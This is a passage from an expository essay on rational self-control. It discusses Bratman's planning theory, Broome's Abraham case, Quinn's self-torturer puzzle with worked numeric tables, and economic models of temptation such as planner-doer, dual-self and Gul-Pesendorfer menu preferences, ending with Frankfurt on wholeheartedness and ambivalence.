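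Gold accepts this. On her account, resisting temptation is instrumentally rational for a slice that identifies with the person, and giving in is instrumentally rational for one that doesn't. Instrumental reasoning can't decide between the slice and the person, because it has to start from someone's ends, and theirs differ. If we took the person's side because more of her life benefits, we would also have to say that she should put a group's interests before her own, because a group has more lives.

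### Regret and self-governance

Bratman doesn't ask an agent to bargain with her earlier self, but he does give weight to how she will later see her choice. Under his no-regret condition, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) set it out, an agent should keep a resolution only if

- she would be glad at the end of the plan that she had kept it
- she would regret it then if she had not.

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) considers someone who likes to work after dinner and so has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. At the table, she decides that a second glass would be better just this once. Bratman thinks there is a presumption in favour of her policy because stable plans are useful. Her present judgement would normally override the policy, since sticking to it regardless would be "policy worship". But if she knows that she would regret drinking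 the second glass and be glad to have refused it, her present judgement no longer has the authority to override the policy. This is because, he argues, a planning agent normally identifies with how she will see things later.

Bratman also argues that the policy has a better claim than her wish for another glass to represent where she stands, because it organises her thought and action over many evenings, while the wish concerns only this evening. He counts both arguments as arguments from instrumental rationality, because he takes it to include an agent's policies and commitments as well as her ranking of the options in front of her.

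If she cares about the regret she anticipates, her present ranking should already reflect it, and she may still want the wine. If she doesn't, we need an explanation of why a preference she will have at midnight should count against the one she has at dinner. Regret also depends on when she looks back. She might be annoyed that night about the work she didn't do and remember the dinner fondly twenty years later. Bratman answers that the plan determines which later time is relevant, but this doesn't show that her attitude at that time is the right one. Hinchman, in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), offers a counterexample to Bratman's condition and argues that it should concern whether the agent can trust herself.

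In his later work, Bratman looks for something the agent cares about while tempted that could give weight to her resolution. He considers a desire to be steadfast, but thinks this alone would be only a liking for tidiness. She might want her earlier efforts not to go to waste, but she may not yet have put any effort into a resolution she made this morning. He proposes that she wants to govern her own life over time, and values this for its own sake.

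The saver in the shop might prefer the coat when she considers only the coat and the money. If she also wants to govern her life over time, she has another reason to keep her resolution. When this matters enough to her, her judgement can shift back in favour of saving. Bratman accepts that other ends will sometimes outweigh self-governance. He also denies that Ulysses governs himself while tied to the mast.

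If the saver's judgement does shift back, she now thinks it best to transfer the money. Resisting is then instrumentally rational in the ordinary sense, and she no longer has to act against her preferences. This explains how willpower can be rational for someone who cares about self-governance, but not whether she ought to care about it. According to Gold, Bratman claims only that planning agents have good reasons to have self-governance as an end, not that rationality requires it.

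The philosopher Christine Korsgaard offers a stronger reason to take the side of the whole person. Much of what we do takes years, and we can do it only if we regard our later selves as ourselves. Gold finds this argument promising but wonders whether it always favours the individual, because some projects might lead us to identify with a group instead. The argument also has less force in small cases, since the saver can buy a coat this month and still regard herself as someone with a career, a family and a pension to think about.

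Korsgaard's argument and the claim that we should value self-governance both go beyond instrumental rationality, because they concern which ends or which point of view an agent should adopt. Thoma concludes that without such an argument, we can say only that people ordinarily have desires that support resisting many temptations. The saver probably has such desires, since she has wanted to save at the start of every month. But if on payday she cared only about the coat, buying it would not be instrumentally irrational.

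## Conflicting aims within stable preferences

The saver loses out because her preferences on payday differ from those she had on the 1st. An agent whose preferences never change can also lose out if she has several aims and no fixed rate at which she would trade one for another. She may be unable to rank some pairs of options, or her preferences may be circular, so that she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. An ideal agent has neither problem, because completeness rules out the first and transitivity rules out the second.

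### Abraham's two decisions

In an example by the philosopher John Broome, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Obeying would show submission to God, and disobeying would save Isaac's life. Broome assumes that these values are so different that neither option is better, and that the two are not equally good either. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Abraham can therefore reasonably set out. At the foot of the mountain he faces much the same choice, and he can reasonably turn back. But by then he has badly damaged Isaac's trust, so he would have done better to stay home.

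Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual test is to improve one of them slightly. In the encyclopedia's example, neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month course in oil painting is better for Kay. If they were exactly equal, a seventh day at the beach would make the holiday better than the course. But Kay finds that the longer holiday, though better than the shorter one, is still no better than the course, so the original options were not equal. Some philosophers doubt that any options are really incommensurable. Even if they are right, comparing two very different options may be so hard that people treat them as incommensurable and run the same risk as Abraham.

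The small improvement in Abraham's case is the trust he keeps by staying at home. He cannot rank the sacrifice against either staying or turning back, although staying is clearly better than turning back. Someone with complete and transitive preferences would set out to obey only if he thought obeying at least as good as staying at home. Since staying is better than turning back, he would also think obeying better than turning back, so he would go through with it.

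Abraham could also avoid the worst result by keeping to a plan. If Bratman is right that a rational agent keeps a plan unless there is some problem with it, Abraham will either stay at home or carry out the sacrifice, depending on what he first decided. Broome himself argues in *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2010) that intending to do something is not a reason to do it. But a rule about whole series of choices would give the same result without appealing to intentions. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, quotes such a rule from Andreou's book *Choosing Well* (2023), under which an agent should not make choices that lead her to an option that differs from another only in being worse in one respect. Turning back differs from staying at home only in the lost trust, so it would break the rule.

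Both solutions have the disturbing consequence that once Abraham has set out, he can avoid irrationality only by killing his son. They also conflict with separability, because he could have spared Isaac without fault if he had woken up at the foot of the mountain with no history. Ferrero's objection about Sartre's young man also applies, since the damage Abraham has already done seems a poor reason to continue. More plausibly, he made his mistake at home. If he could foresee that he would probably turn back, he should have seen that setting out would probably lead to something worse than staying. This criticism does not require him to sacrifice Isaac, but it applies only if he could predict that he would turn back.

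### The self-torturer

The best-known example of cyclic preferences comes from *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its 1,001 settings range from 0, which is no current, to 1,000, which is excruciating. Once a week he can try all the settings, but he must then return to the one he was at and either stay there or move up by one for $10,000. He can never permanently go back down. The increases are so small that he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. If he accepts every offer, he will reach the top after about nineteen years with $10 million.

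The puzzle arises from three claims:

1. For any two neighbouring settings, he prefers the higher one, because it feels the same and pays $10,000 more.
2. He prefers setting 0 with no money to setting 1,000 with $10 million.
3. None of these preferences is irrational.

He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000. If his preferences were transitive, he would prefer 1,000 to 0, but he doesn't. If he acts on his preference every week, he will end up in agony and would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. Unlike Thoma's TV viewer, he ranks the settings the same way throughout.

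Quinn thought most of us are like this man in some way. One more bite of food gives us pleasure and won't make us look fatter, but a great many bites will. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, likewise treats the puzzle as a clear example of a common situation, in which an act has insubstantial effects on its own but significant ones if repeated. The saver would face it if she had a weakness for £3 coffees instead of coats. No single coffee would determine whether she had decent savings, but seventy would cost £210.

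Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, add a man with amnesia to the puzzle. Each week he forgets the earlier offers, thinks an accidental injury is causing his pain, and has no reason to expect another offer. He also ends up at the highest setting, but he seems unlucky rather than irrational. Since both men face the same choice each week, a solution has to explain why it matters that one of them knows about the whole series of offers.

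### Is there a best place to stop?

Orthodox decision theorists deny that the first claim can be true of a rational person. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, gives their answer in terms of marginal value. The first $10,000 may change a poor man's life, but each further payment is worth less to him than the one before. If every increase in current is equally bad, the next payment must eventually stop being worth the extra pain. Economists use the same reasoning to find the best level of pollution, beyond which more pollution would do society more harm than good.

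Suppose, for example, that each setting adds 1 unit of pain, and that the money from n settings is worth 20√n units to him:

| Setting | Money | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | $1 million | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 | $1.01 million | 200.9975 | 101 | 99.9975 |
| 400 | $4 million | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | 632 | 1,000 | −368 |

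Quinn's self-torturer should stop at setting 100. He would prefer setting 0 to setting 1,000, as Quinn supposed, but he would not prefer 101 to 100, and his preferences would not form a cycle.

This assumes that setting 101 is more painful than setting 100 although he can't feel the difference. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy defend the assumption by imagining a trial period in which he repeatedly describes how each setting feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" in 3.7% of the trials and "slightly painful" in the rest, but call the next setting "moderately painful" in 4%. Since he can easily tell the first setting from the last, there must be differences like this somewhere in the series. Arntzenius and McCarthy conclude that he should expect slightly more pain at the higher setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now, and that what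 he would say on other occasions doesn't show that he now feels any difference.

They also object that the orthodox answer has implausible implications for single choices. Their example is Barry, who has mild chronic back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make his back worse by an amount he can't notice. Barry would be foolish to refuse, even if his pain happened to match the setting at which a self-torturer should stop. Budolfson raises a similar difficulty for his own side. If the man starts at the best setting, knows that it is, and gets a single offer to move up by one, orthodox theory implies that he should turn down $10,000 to avoid a change he can't feel.

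In the table, accepting this offer would leave him only 0.0025 units worse off, so an orthodox theorist can say that it would be a mistake too small for us to notice. The offer may also look irresistible because we forget that he already has $1 million and will be in pain for the rest of his life. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the payments could get larger at each step so that they remained attractive. But if no sum of money could compensate for the agony at the top setting, and pain and money can be measured on one scale, then at least one payment must be too small to compensate for the pain that comes with it. Someone who insists that every payment is worth taking has to deny that there is such a scale. Many people may indeed lack one, but an orthodox theorist will say that this makes them irrational.

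Tenenbaum and Raffman's example of smoking is harder for orthodox theory to handle, because each cigarette may be no worse than the last. Suppose each one gives a smoker the same pleasure and has one chance in 100,000 of causing cancer, whatever she has smoked before. If she smokes twenty a day for forty years, her chance of getting cancer is about 95%. She might sensibly want to smoke a few and then stop. But if the first cigarette was worth the risk, so is the next, and orthodox theory seems to allow her only to smoke at every opportunity or never to smoke. The same reasoning applies to a parent who skips the child's car seat for one short trip. A defender of orthodox theory could say that the pleasure of smoking fades, or that the smoker is wrong to take even the first risk. The second reply is hard to accept in general, since we all take small risks that we would not take every day.

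### Stopping according to a plan

Quinn's solution was that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. Bratman reaches a similar conclusion from his no-regret condition. Bratman argues that if the man has planned to stop at 25 but carries on, he has little reason to expect that he will keep to any later decision, and he can expect to continue to 1,000 and regret it.

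Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why a rational person should expect this of himself. He knows that the top setting is unacceptable, so he has good reason to think he will stop before he reaches it. Suppose he goes on to 26 and stops. He has $10,000 more than he planned, feels no different, and prefers the result. A strict planning theory seems to imply that he was irrational, but it is hard to see what he did wrong. Someone with a record of exceeding his limits would be wise to treat 25 as firm, but that is a precaution against a known weakness, like the ropes for Ulysses.

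Budolfson objects on more practical grounds that even if the man can try every setting at the start, he doesn't know what it is like to live with that pain for years, or how much the money will mean to him once he has both. He can't wisely plan to stop at 25, because he can't tell whether 25 is near the best setting. Budolfson therefore advises him to keep going up until he can tell that he has passed the best point, and then stop.

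Given the values in the table, this advice would be fairly safe. If he noticed his mistake only at 150, his total would still be about 95 out of a possible 100, compared with about 91 if he had cautiously stopped at 50. But the result depends on how quickly the pain worsens. Budolfson compares the case to a game in which a player can win another $10,000 each day but loses $100 if he stays in too long. That player can reasonably wait until he is sure. The self-torturer can't undo a step that takes him too far, so if the pain might rise sharply, he should stop while he is still in doubt.

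### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman think that the self-torturer's difficulty comes from a kind of aim that orthodox theory leaves out. They call it a vague project, meaning one that someone does not complete at any definite moment. Their main example is writing a book. It is vague how good the book has to be and how long it may take, and the following all seem true:

- Writing the book takes many moments of work.
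- The writer could have skipped any one of those moments and still written it.
- At many of them she would have preferred to do something else, because that moment was so unlikely to make a difference.
- If she had done something else every time she preferred to, there would be no book.
- She would rather work at every one of those moments than not write the book at all.

On a Sunday afternoon, the writer thinks about reading one more newspaper article but goes back to work instead. After her book comes out, she realises that she could have read the article and finished the book anyway. She still doesn't regret going back to work, and it was not irrational.

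Someone who wants to buy milk and passes seven shops on the way home can skip any of the first six, but if she skips them all, she has to stop at the seventh. The writer never reaches a point where she has to put down the newspaper and work, because one more minute of reading won't ruin the book, however little she has done.

According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, the project therefore requires only that the writer do enough work over the whole period. It also permits her to work at moments when, considering only that moment, she would prefer to do something else. She doesn't need a resolution about when to work. If she planned to write on Monday, wrote on Tuesday instead, and finished a good book, she met the requirement. Tenenbaum and Raffman think this follows from the ordinary principle that a rational person takes the necessary means to her ends, so they don't need a separate principle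 about keeping plans.

The self-torturer has two such projects: living a life fairly free of pain and making enough money. The first permits him to refuse an offer even though he prefers to accept it, but the second rules out refusing every offer. He is rational if he stops somewhere that satisfies both. Barry has no series of injections ahead of him, so the project of avoiding pain doesn't permit him to refuse, and he should take the money. The man with amnesia doesn't know that he is in a series, so he isn't irrational. If someone's projects cannot both succeed, such as making as much money as possible and having no pain at all, he has to revise at least one, but instrumental rationality doesn't determine which.

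On this view, a writer who never gets round to her book has been irrational over the years, though perhaps not at any particular moment. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality". If they are right, such cases are counterexamples to Hedden's time-slice view, which rules them out. Andreou doubts that the individual moments are free of irrationality. On her view, as Supèr explains it in *Instrumental rationality in temporally and collectively extended action*, an activity that lasts for years is also going on at each moment during those years. Someone eating her daily treat may be ruining her health at that moment, and can be irrational then. This is convincing for a treat in the middle of a long habit, but less so for the first one, when nothing yet makes it part of ruining her health rather than of eating sensibly.

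Critics have also questioned whether vague projects require a new theory. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, compares them to the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet if we keep going, no heap remains. Most people assume that one of the plausible steps is wrong, even if they can't say which, rather than accept that a heap can contain no sand. Elson argues that vague projects give us no reason to revise decision theory if they are only examples of this paradox, and that Tenenbaum and Raffman fail to show that the self-torturer is more than an example of it.

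A blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), argues that our interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree rather than vague, and that the same is true of writing a book. A writer usually wants a better book, not just one that meets a vague standard of "good enough", so each session counts for a little, and she can weigh it in the ordinary way against reading the newspaper. This seems right about pain and many books. It fits less well when success mostly means finishing something, such as a memo due before a meeting, and it doesn't help the smoker, whose risk rises by about the same small amount with each cigarette.

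### Good, okay and terrible

Andreou also accepts that the self-torturer's cyclic preferences can be rational, but she doesn't appeal to his projects to explain why. In *Choosing Well* she argues that besides comparing options, people put them into categories such as "good", "okay" and "terrible". The self-torturer's categories have a clear order even though his preferences are cyclic. A low setting with a fair amount of money is good, and the highest setting is terrible. Andreou holds that an agent must not end up with an option in a lower category than she could have reached.

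The boundaries between the categories are vague, so no single step clearly takes the man from good to merely okay. Andreou therefore applies her principle to the whole series of choices. Wherever he stops, he will prefer some other setting, so that alone can't put him at fault. He is at fault if he ends up with a terrible setting when good ones were available. In practice this is close to Tenenbaum and Raffman's advice, because both let him stop anywhere within an acceptable range.

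Budolfson replies that orthodox theory explains the categories better. If the man's well-being rises to a peak and then falls, the settings near the peak will be good and those far beyond it terrible. Andreou still has to explain why it is rational to prefer the next setting even at the peak. Budolfson suggests she might use the principle that it is rational to prefer an option that is significantly better in one respect and not significantly worse in any other. But many people would reject this principle because someone who followed it every week would end up in agony. Andreou can answer that her rule about categories stops him in time. The dispute then depends on whether it is worse to give up transitivity or to say that the man should refuse $10,000 to avoid a difference he can't feel.

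Thoma argues that Andreou could do without the categories once she evaluates whole series of choices. One alternative is a rule from the theory of voting and tournaments, which excludes any option that another option "covers". Option X covers option Y if the agent prefers X to Y and also prefers X to everything she prefers Y to. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and a money pump would leave her with A minus a small payment. A covers A minus the payment, so the rule excludes that outcome, though it permits A, B and C. Similarly, the self-torturer prefers a setting with little pain and plenty of money to setting 1,000, and to every setting that he likes less than 1,000. The rule therefore excludes 1,000, using only his preferences.

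Thoma doubts, however, that either preferences or categories are the ultimate standard. A person usually starts from what she likes and dislikes about her options, such as less pain or more money, and only then forms an overall preference or calls an option "great". She can get this step wrong, as Thoma's TV viewer may when she prefers a second episode.

### Must a rational agent have tidy preferences?

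A person who cared only about money would go to setting 1,000 without regret, and one who cared only about comfort would never leave 0. Having one simple aim is therefore an easy way to avoid these conflicts, but not the only way. The man in the table cares about both pain and money, and he has no conflict because he has an exact rate of exchange between them. The ideal agent can have any number of aims, provided it always knows how much of one is worth giving up for another.

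The main argument that rationality requires such exact trade-offs is that people without them suffer avoidable losses. But Abraham can avoid his loss without ranking obedience against his son's life, and the self-torturer can stop at a reasonable setting without making his preferences transitive. The examples support a requirement to avoid plainly worse results, and having complete and transitive preferences is one way to meet it. The other ways require an agent to consider the series of choices as a whole, and sometimes to choose because of options that are no longer available. Someone who accepts separability cannot choose in this way, so the argument for complete and transitive preferences is much stronger for her.

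In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues for a similarly limited conclusion, that instrumental rationality requires complete and transitive preferences only of agents who want to be disposed to choose the same way at different times and in different contexts. Many people want this to some degree, because being steady makes them easier to rely on and saves them from reconsidering everything. But it is one desire among others, and someone who lacks it isn't making a mistake about how to get what she wants.

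Tenenbaum and Raffman distinguish two idealisations in orthodox theory. The first is that the agent is fully rational, which a theory of rationality should assume. The second, which they regard as only a simplification, is that her aims are precise enough for the axioms to apply to them. Budolfson suggests a compromise in which coherence always counts in favour of a set of preferences but isn't always necessary for rationality. Perfectly coherent preferences might serve our ends best if we had unlimited time and attention, but we don't, so we have good reason to fall short of them. This is plausible for the self-torturer, who might find his best setting if he understood pain and money better, but less plausible for Abraham. More time to think would help Abraham only if there were a correct rate of exchange between obeying God and saving Isaac, and in Broome's example there isn't one.

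## Models that divide the agent into several selves

On payday, the saver in the shop may want the coat and also want not to buy it. If she leaves without it, the effort of resisting may have spoiled her afternoon. Discount curves leave this effort out, and so do arguments about whether resisting is rational. Some economists have tried to model it by dividing the agent into parts. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* quotes Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1980 that people sometimes behave as if one self wanted clean lungs and another adored tobacco.

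### Planners and doers

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, wanted to explain why people used Christmas clubs, savings schemes that for many years paid no interest. In standard theory, a consumer can't make herself better off by restricting her choices. Strotz's theory could explain that people bind themselves because they expect their preferences to change, but Shefrin and Thaler thought this was only half an explanation. Suppose a man shopping at three o'clock prefers fish for dinner but knows that by dinner time he will prefer meat. He has no reason to buy fish unless he thinks his afternoon preference is the right one. They concluded that a theory of self-control needs to give a person two sets of preferences at the same time, as well as preferences that change.

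In the planner-doer model, a person consists of one planner and a series of doers, one for each period of her life. Each doer controls what she spends in its own period and cares only about its own satisfaction. If nothing restrained the first doer, it would borrow against her whole future income and spend it all. The planner cares about the satisfaction of all the doers but does not directly control spending. It can impose rules, such as a ban on borrowing, or it can make a doer feel guilty. Guilt makes the doer spend less, but also makes it enjoy its spending less. Rules avoid this loss of enjoyment, but they are less flexible and may need outside enforcement.

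In explaining Thaler's work, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) wrote that self-control problems can stop people from carrying out their best plans even if they can work out what those plans are. The planner's difficulty is therefore not a lack of thinking power, and even Bratman's frictionless deliberator could have a doer who doesn't follow the plan.

*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine 2006) gives the two selves more in common. The long-run self and the short-run self agree about how good each outcome is today, but the short-run self ignores the future. In each period the long-run self decides how much self-control to use, which lowers the utility of both, and the short-run self then acts. The loss of utility depends on where people keep their money. The short-run self at the bank gains nothing from cash that a later self will spend, so the long-run self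 can limit withdrawals with almost no loss. Once the short-run self has the cash in her hand, the loss from restraining her is larger. The model therefore predicts that people will spend a small cash windfall in full but save part of an unexpected payment into the bank.

### Preferences over menus

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model temptation without dividing the agent. They consider someone who chooses a menu in the morning and a dish from that menu at lunchtime. In the morning she would rather eat salad than a burger, but she knows that she will crave a burger at lunch. Her preferences over menus can then show how the craving affects her:

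- If she ranks a menu with only salad above a menu with both dishes, the burger tempts her.
- If she also ranks the menu with both above a menu with only the burger, she expects to resist.
- If she is indifferent between the last two menus, she expects to give in.

Gul and Pesendorfer lay down four axioms for these preferences. The first three correspond to von Neumann and Morgenstern's: her ranking of menus is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and it satisfies independence. The fourth, set betweenness, concerns what happens when someone merges two menus. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the merged menu, written A ∪ B, must be no better than A and no worse than B:

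if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B.

An agent who is never tempted is indifferent between A and the merged menu, because she can ignore the dishes from B. Set betweenness allows the extra dishes to make her worse off, within limits. Set betweenness follows if a dish she doesn't choose can never benefit her and only the most tempting dish on the menu harms her.

They prove that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if she values a menu A by a formula of this kind:

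U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y can each be any dish on the menu. Here u gives the value of a dish when she has no alternative, and v measures how tempting it is. At lunch she picks the dish with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the gap between the v of the most tempting dish and the v of the dish she eats.

Suppose salad has a u of 10 and a v of 0. The burger has a u of 6, and its v is 3 on an ordinary day and 5 on a day when she craves it more.

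| Menu | What she eats | Calculation | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | (10 + 0) − 0 | 10 |
| Burger only, v = 3 | Burger | (6 + 3) − 3 | 6 |
| Both, burger's v = 3 | Salad | (10 + 0) − 3 | 7 |
| Both, burger's v = 5 | Burger | (6 + 5) − 5 | 6 |

On the ordinary day, salad scores 10 and the burger 9, so she eats the salad, but resisting the burger lowers her utility by 3. In the morning she would therefore give up to 3 units of utility to go to a restaurant that serves no burgers, even though she would order the salad in either place. Strotz's sophisticated agent would give up nothing if she was sure she would order the salad. Experimenters can look for this difference by letting people pay to shorten their menus.

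When the burger's v is 5, it scores 11 and she gives in. The menu is then worth 6, the same as a menu with only the burger. Resisting would have left her with 10 − 5 = 5. She will never bear a self-control cost of more than 4, because that is all she loses by eating the burger.

### Tempted but consistent

This agent's preferences do not change between morning and lunch. What she ranks is each dish together with the menu she chose it from. When the burger's v is 5, her ranking at both times is

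1. salad when there is no burger (10)
2. the burger (6)
3. salad when there is a burger (5).

At lunch the first option is gone, so she takes the second. Her ranking of the options never changes, so she is not tempted in the sense of temporarily reversing her preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer use the word in a different sense, in which one dish tempts her away from another if its presence makes choosing the other less attractive.

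An agent can feel temptation and pay to avoid it while having stable preferences, following her plans and acting on one coherent ranking. She differs from the usual ideal agent only in what her preferences are about. Seeing a saver pay for a locked account is therefore not enough to infer that her preferences are unstable. In a later paper, *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) say that with finitely many periods, their model can produce all the behaviour that models with changing preferences produce.

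Whether removing a temptation benefits the agent depends on which of the two kinds of model is used. If her morning and lunchtime selves have different preferences, taking the burger off the menu helps one self at the other's expense. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent has the same preferences throughout, and taking the burger off the menu makes her better off according to those preferences.

Their approach resembles Machina's proposal for Rhoda, as they point out. Both restore consistency by letting preferences depend on more than the final prize. The axioms exclude some patterns of choice, so they have a reply to a critic who might object that anyone can look consistent if we describe her options in enough detail. But the axioms may exclude too many patterns. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that set betweenness is too restrictive. One of their cases,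 as Fudenberg and Levine interpret it, is a dieter who can't predict which of two foods will tempt her.

Suppose that each day she craves either a burger or a pizza, with equal chances, and that resisting the one she craves lowers the value of her meal by 3. With a menu of salad and burger, she has to resist on half of the days, so the menu is worth 8.5 on average, and so is a menu of salad and pizza. If she merges the two menus, she has to resist something every day, and the merged menu is worth only 7. This is less than either original, so her preferences violate set betweenness, although nothing about them seems odd. Gul and Pesendorfer mention similar exceptions, such as temptations that add up, and say they exclude them to stay close to the standard model.

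### Where the conflict went

The 3 in the example measures how much the diner loses by struggling with temptation, but the model doesn't describe the struggle itself. A second diner might feel no craving for burgers but hate the smell of frying. He values salad in a quiet café at 10, salad beside the fryer at 7, and a burger at 6. He chooses the same menus and lunches as the first diner, so the same u and v fit him exactly. We call her case a conflict and his a nuisance because we know how they feel, but the axioms don't cover feelings. This is no problem for an economist who only wants to predict their choices.

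It is also hard to explain in this model how giving in can be a mistake. When the burger's v is 5, eating it is her best option once both dishes are in front of her. She may wish she had gone to another restaurant, but she can't regret her order, and she isn't akratic. The saver who regrets buying the coat, however, often thinks she should have resisted it in the shop.

Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, point out that she still has two rankings at lunch: v, which describes what she is tempted to eat, and u + v, which describes what she chooses. The conflict between her morning and lunchtime selves is now a conflict at lunch itself. They model it as a contest between a doer, who wants the highest v, and a planner, who wants the highest u + v. Each uses mental energy to get its way, and its chance of winning is its share of the total energy used.

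On the ordinary day, the doer gains 3 if she eats the burger instead of the salad, and the planner gains 1 if she eats the salad. In equilibrium they spend energy in proportion to what they have at stake, so she eats the burger three times out of four. In the morning she judges the menu by u alone, and expects

¼ × 10 + ¾ × 6 = 7.

Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives the same result, and Bénabou and Pycia prove that the two models always agree. But Gul and Pesendorfer's diner eats the salad every day and dislikes the effort, while this diner usually fails to eat it. We can't tell from a diner's preferences over menus which model describes her, but we could tell from a record of her lunches.

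In Bénabou and Pycia's version, she can fail by the standard she held that morning. The model also covers reminders, which were a problem for discounting. If the smell of burgers doubles the effect of the doer's energy, the odds of giving in rise from 3:1 to 6:1, even though the menu is the same. But the model still only compares two amounts of effort and calculates a probability. Rajagopalan (2021), in *Inclusive Rationality*, complains that in standard economic models the struggle is already over or never happened. That seems a fair criticism of Gul and Pesendorfer's model, and only slightly less fair of this one.

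### Are the selves real?

Some psychologists take talk of several selves quite literally. Bloom's *First Person Plural* (2008) presents the view that each of us contains many selves that have different desires and compete for control. Shefrin and Thaler say only that people behave as if they had two sets of preferences. Fudenberg and Levine cite brain scans that link impulsive and planned behaviour to different areas, but add that their model could equally describe one self with two subsystems.

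Their mathematics supports this caution, because they prove that the game between the two selves has the same outcome as a single agent's decision problem in which self-control has a cost. Once we know that cost, we can make the same predictions without the selves. But thinking about selves may help us guess what the cost is like. If self-control uses the same limited mental resources as memory and reasoning, each extra bit of self-control should be harder than the last.

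This can change what the diner orders. Suppose the restaurant adds a sandwich with a u of 8.5 and a v of 1, and the cost of self-control is now the square of the gap in v, divided by 3. The cost of choosing salad over an ordinary burger is still 3² / 3 = 3.

| Menu | Salad | Sandwich | Burger | What she eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad and sandwich | 9.67 | 8.5 | – | Salad |
| Salad, sandwich and burger | 7 | 7.17 | 6 | Sandwich |

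She switches from salad to the sandwich when the burger is on the menu, though she doesn't eat the burger. The sandwich is a compromise that she needs only when the stronger temptation is present. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's formula she would choose salad both times, because u + v is 10 for salad, 9.5 for the sandwich and 9 for the burger. Fudenberg and Levine show that self-control costs that rise in this way also violate the independence axiom for menus. They see this as a reason to doubt the axiom here, since the argument for it assumes that nobody has to exert self-control between choosing a menu and eating.

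In the standard dual-self model, the short-run self's lifespan depends on how the economist divides up time, which makes it harder to regard that self as a real part of the mind. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, found that the model's predictions change too much when a modeller inserts extra periods in which nobody does anything. The problem disappears if the short-run self cares a little about the future, which suggests that its complete short-sightedness resulted from how the model divided time.

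Grayot (2019), in *From selves to systems*, argues that models with several agents are ambiguous about their concepts and about what exists, and that this can lead to misunderstanding. Evidence for two brain systems doesn't show that there is a planner, because a planner with preferences about a whole lifetime is much like a small person, and a brain region that becomes active when someone sees cake is not.

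These models also keep more of the ideal agent than they seem to. The planner has stable preferences, foresees what the doers will do, chooses the best mixture of rules and guilt, and never gets tired of planning. The ideal agent has become one part of the person, and the models don't explain how that part avoids temptation. Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, makes a related objection that decision theory's account lets one self control later selves only by changing their incentives or options, and proposes team reasoning as another means of control.

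For most purposes, the selves are a modelling device that economists can judge by how well it predicts behaviour. But good predictions do not settle which self has authority over the others when economists assess a person's well-being, a question Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) raise in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*. Fudenberg and Levine choose the long-run self because it shares the short-run self's tastes and also cares about the future. This choice is reasonable in their model because they define the selves that way, but it is less helpful for someone whose two selves have different tastes even in the present.

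### Wholeheartedness

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained inner conflict through people's desires about their own desires, which doesn't require several selves. An unwilling addict wants the drug, but he also wants this desire not to move him. Frankfurt thought that by taking sides in this way, the addict makes one desire more truly his own and treats the other almost as an outside force. Lever (2021), in *A Critique on Sugden's Use of Self-Control*, argues that the economist Robert Sugden relies on the same idea when he identifies self-control problems by whether people recognise two conflicting desires while they are tempted.

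Frankfurt calls a person wholehearted if she is not divided about which of her desires she stands behind. A wholehearted person can still be tempted. The diner might crave a burger and be wholeheartedly against eating it, even on the day she gives in. Ambivalence, in Frankfurt's sense, is a division among the things a person stands behind. He thought it a serious defect, partly because whatever an ambivalent person does, she acts against something she identifies with.

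Sartre's young man, choosing between his mother and the Free French, is probably ambivalent in this sense. Gul and Pesendorfer's model can't represent him because it requires a complete ranking of the options, each considered as if it were the only one available, and he can't rank staying against fighting. Neither option is a temptation, either. The diner would lose nothing she values in the morning if the restaurant stopped serving burgers, whereas the young man would lose the chance to do something he thinks worth doing if the Free French stopped recruiting, even though his decision would be easier.

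Stovall's *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences* (2013) extends the model to someone who is tempted and also unsure what is best. This is closer to the young man's position, but someone who is unsure thinks there may be an answer she could discover, whereas he might know everything relevant and still be torn.

### A defence of ambivalence

Philosophers who defend ambivalence can say that he is torn because he sees his situation correctly. His mother's need and his country's are both important, and neither becomes less so because he can't meet both. If he stopped caring about one to feel undivided, he would be ignoring something that matters. Bernard Williams made the related point that someone who acts for the best in a moral conflict may still reasonably regret what he had to leave undone.

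David Velleman criticised Frankfurt's ideal using the case of one of Freud's patients, who both loved and hated his father. Frankfurt might advise such a man to side with his love and disown his hatred. Velleman argued that the patient was already doing more or less that, that it was making him ill, and that he needed to accept that he had both feelings.

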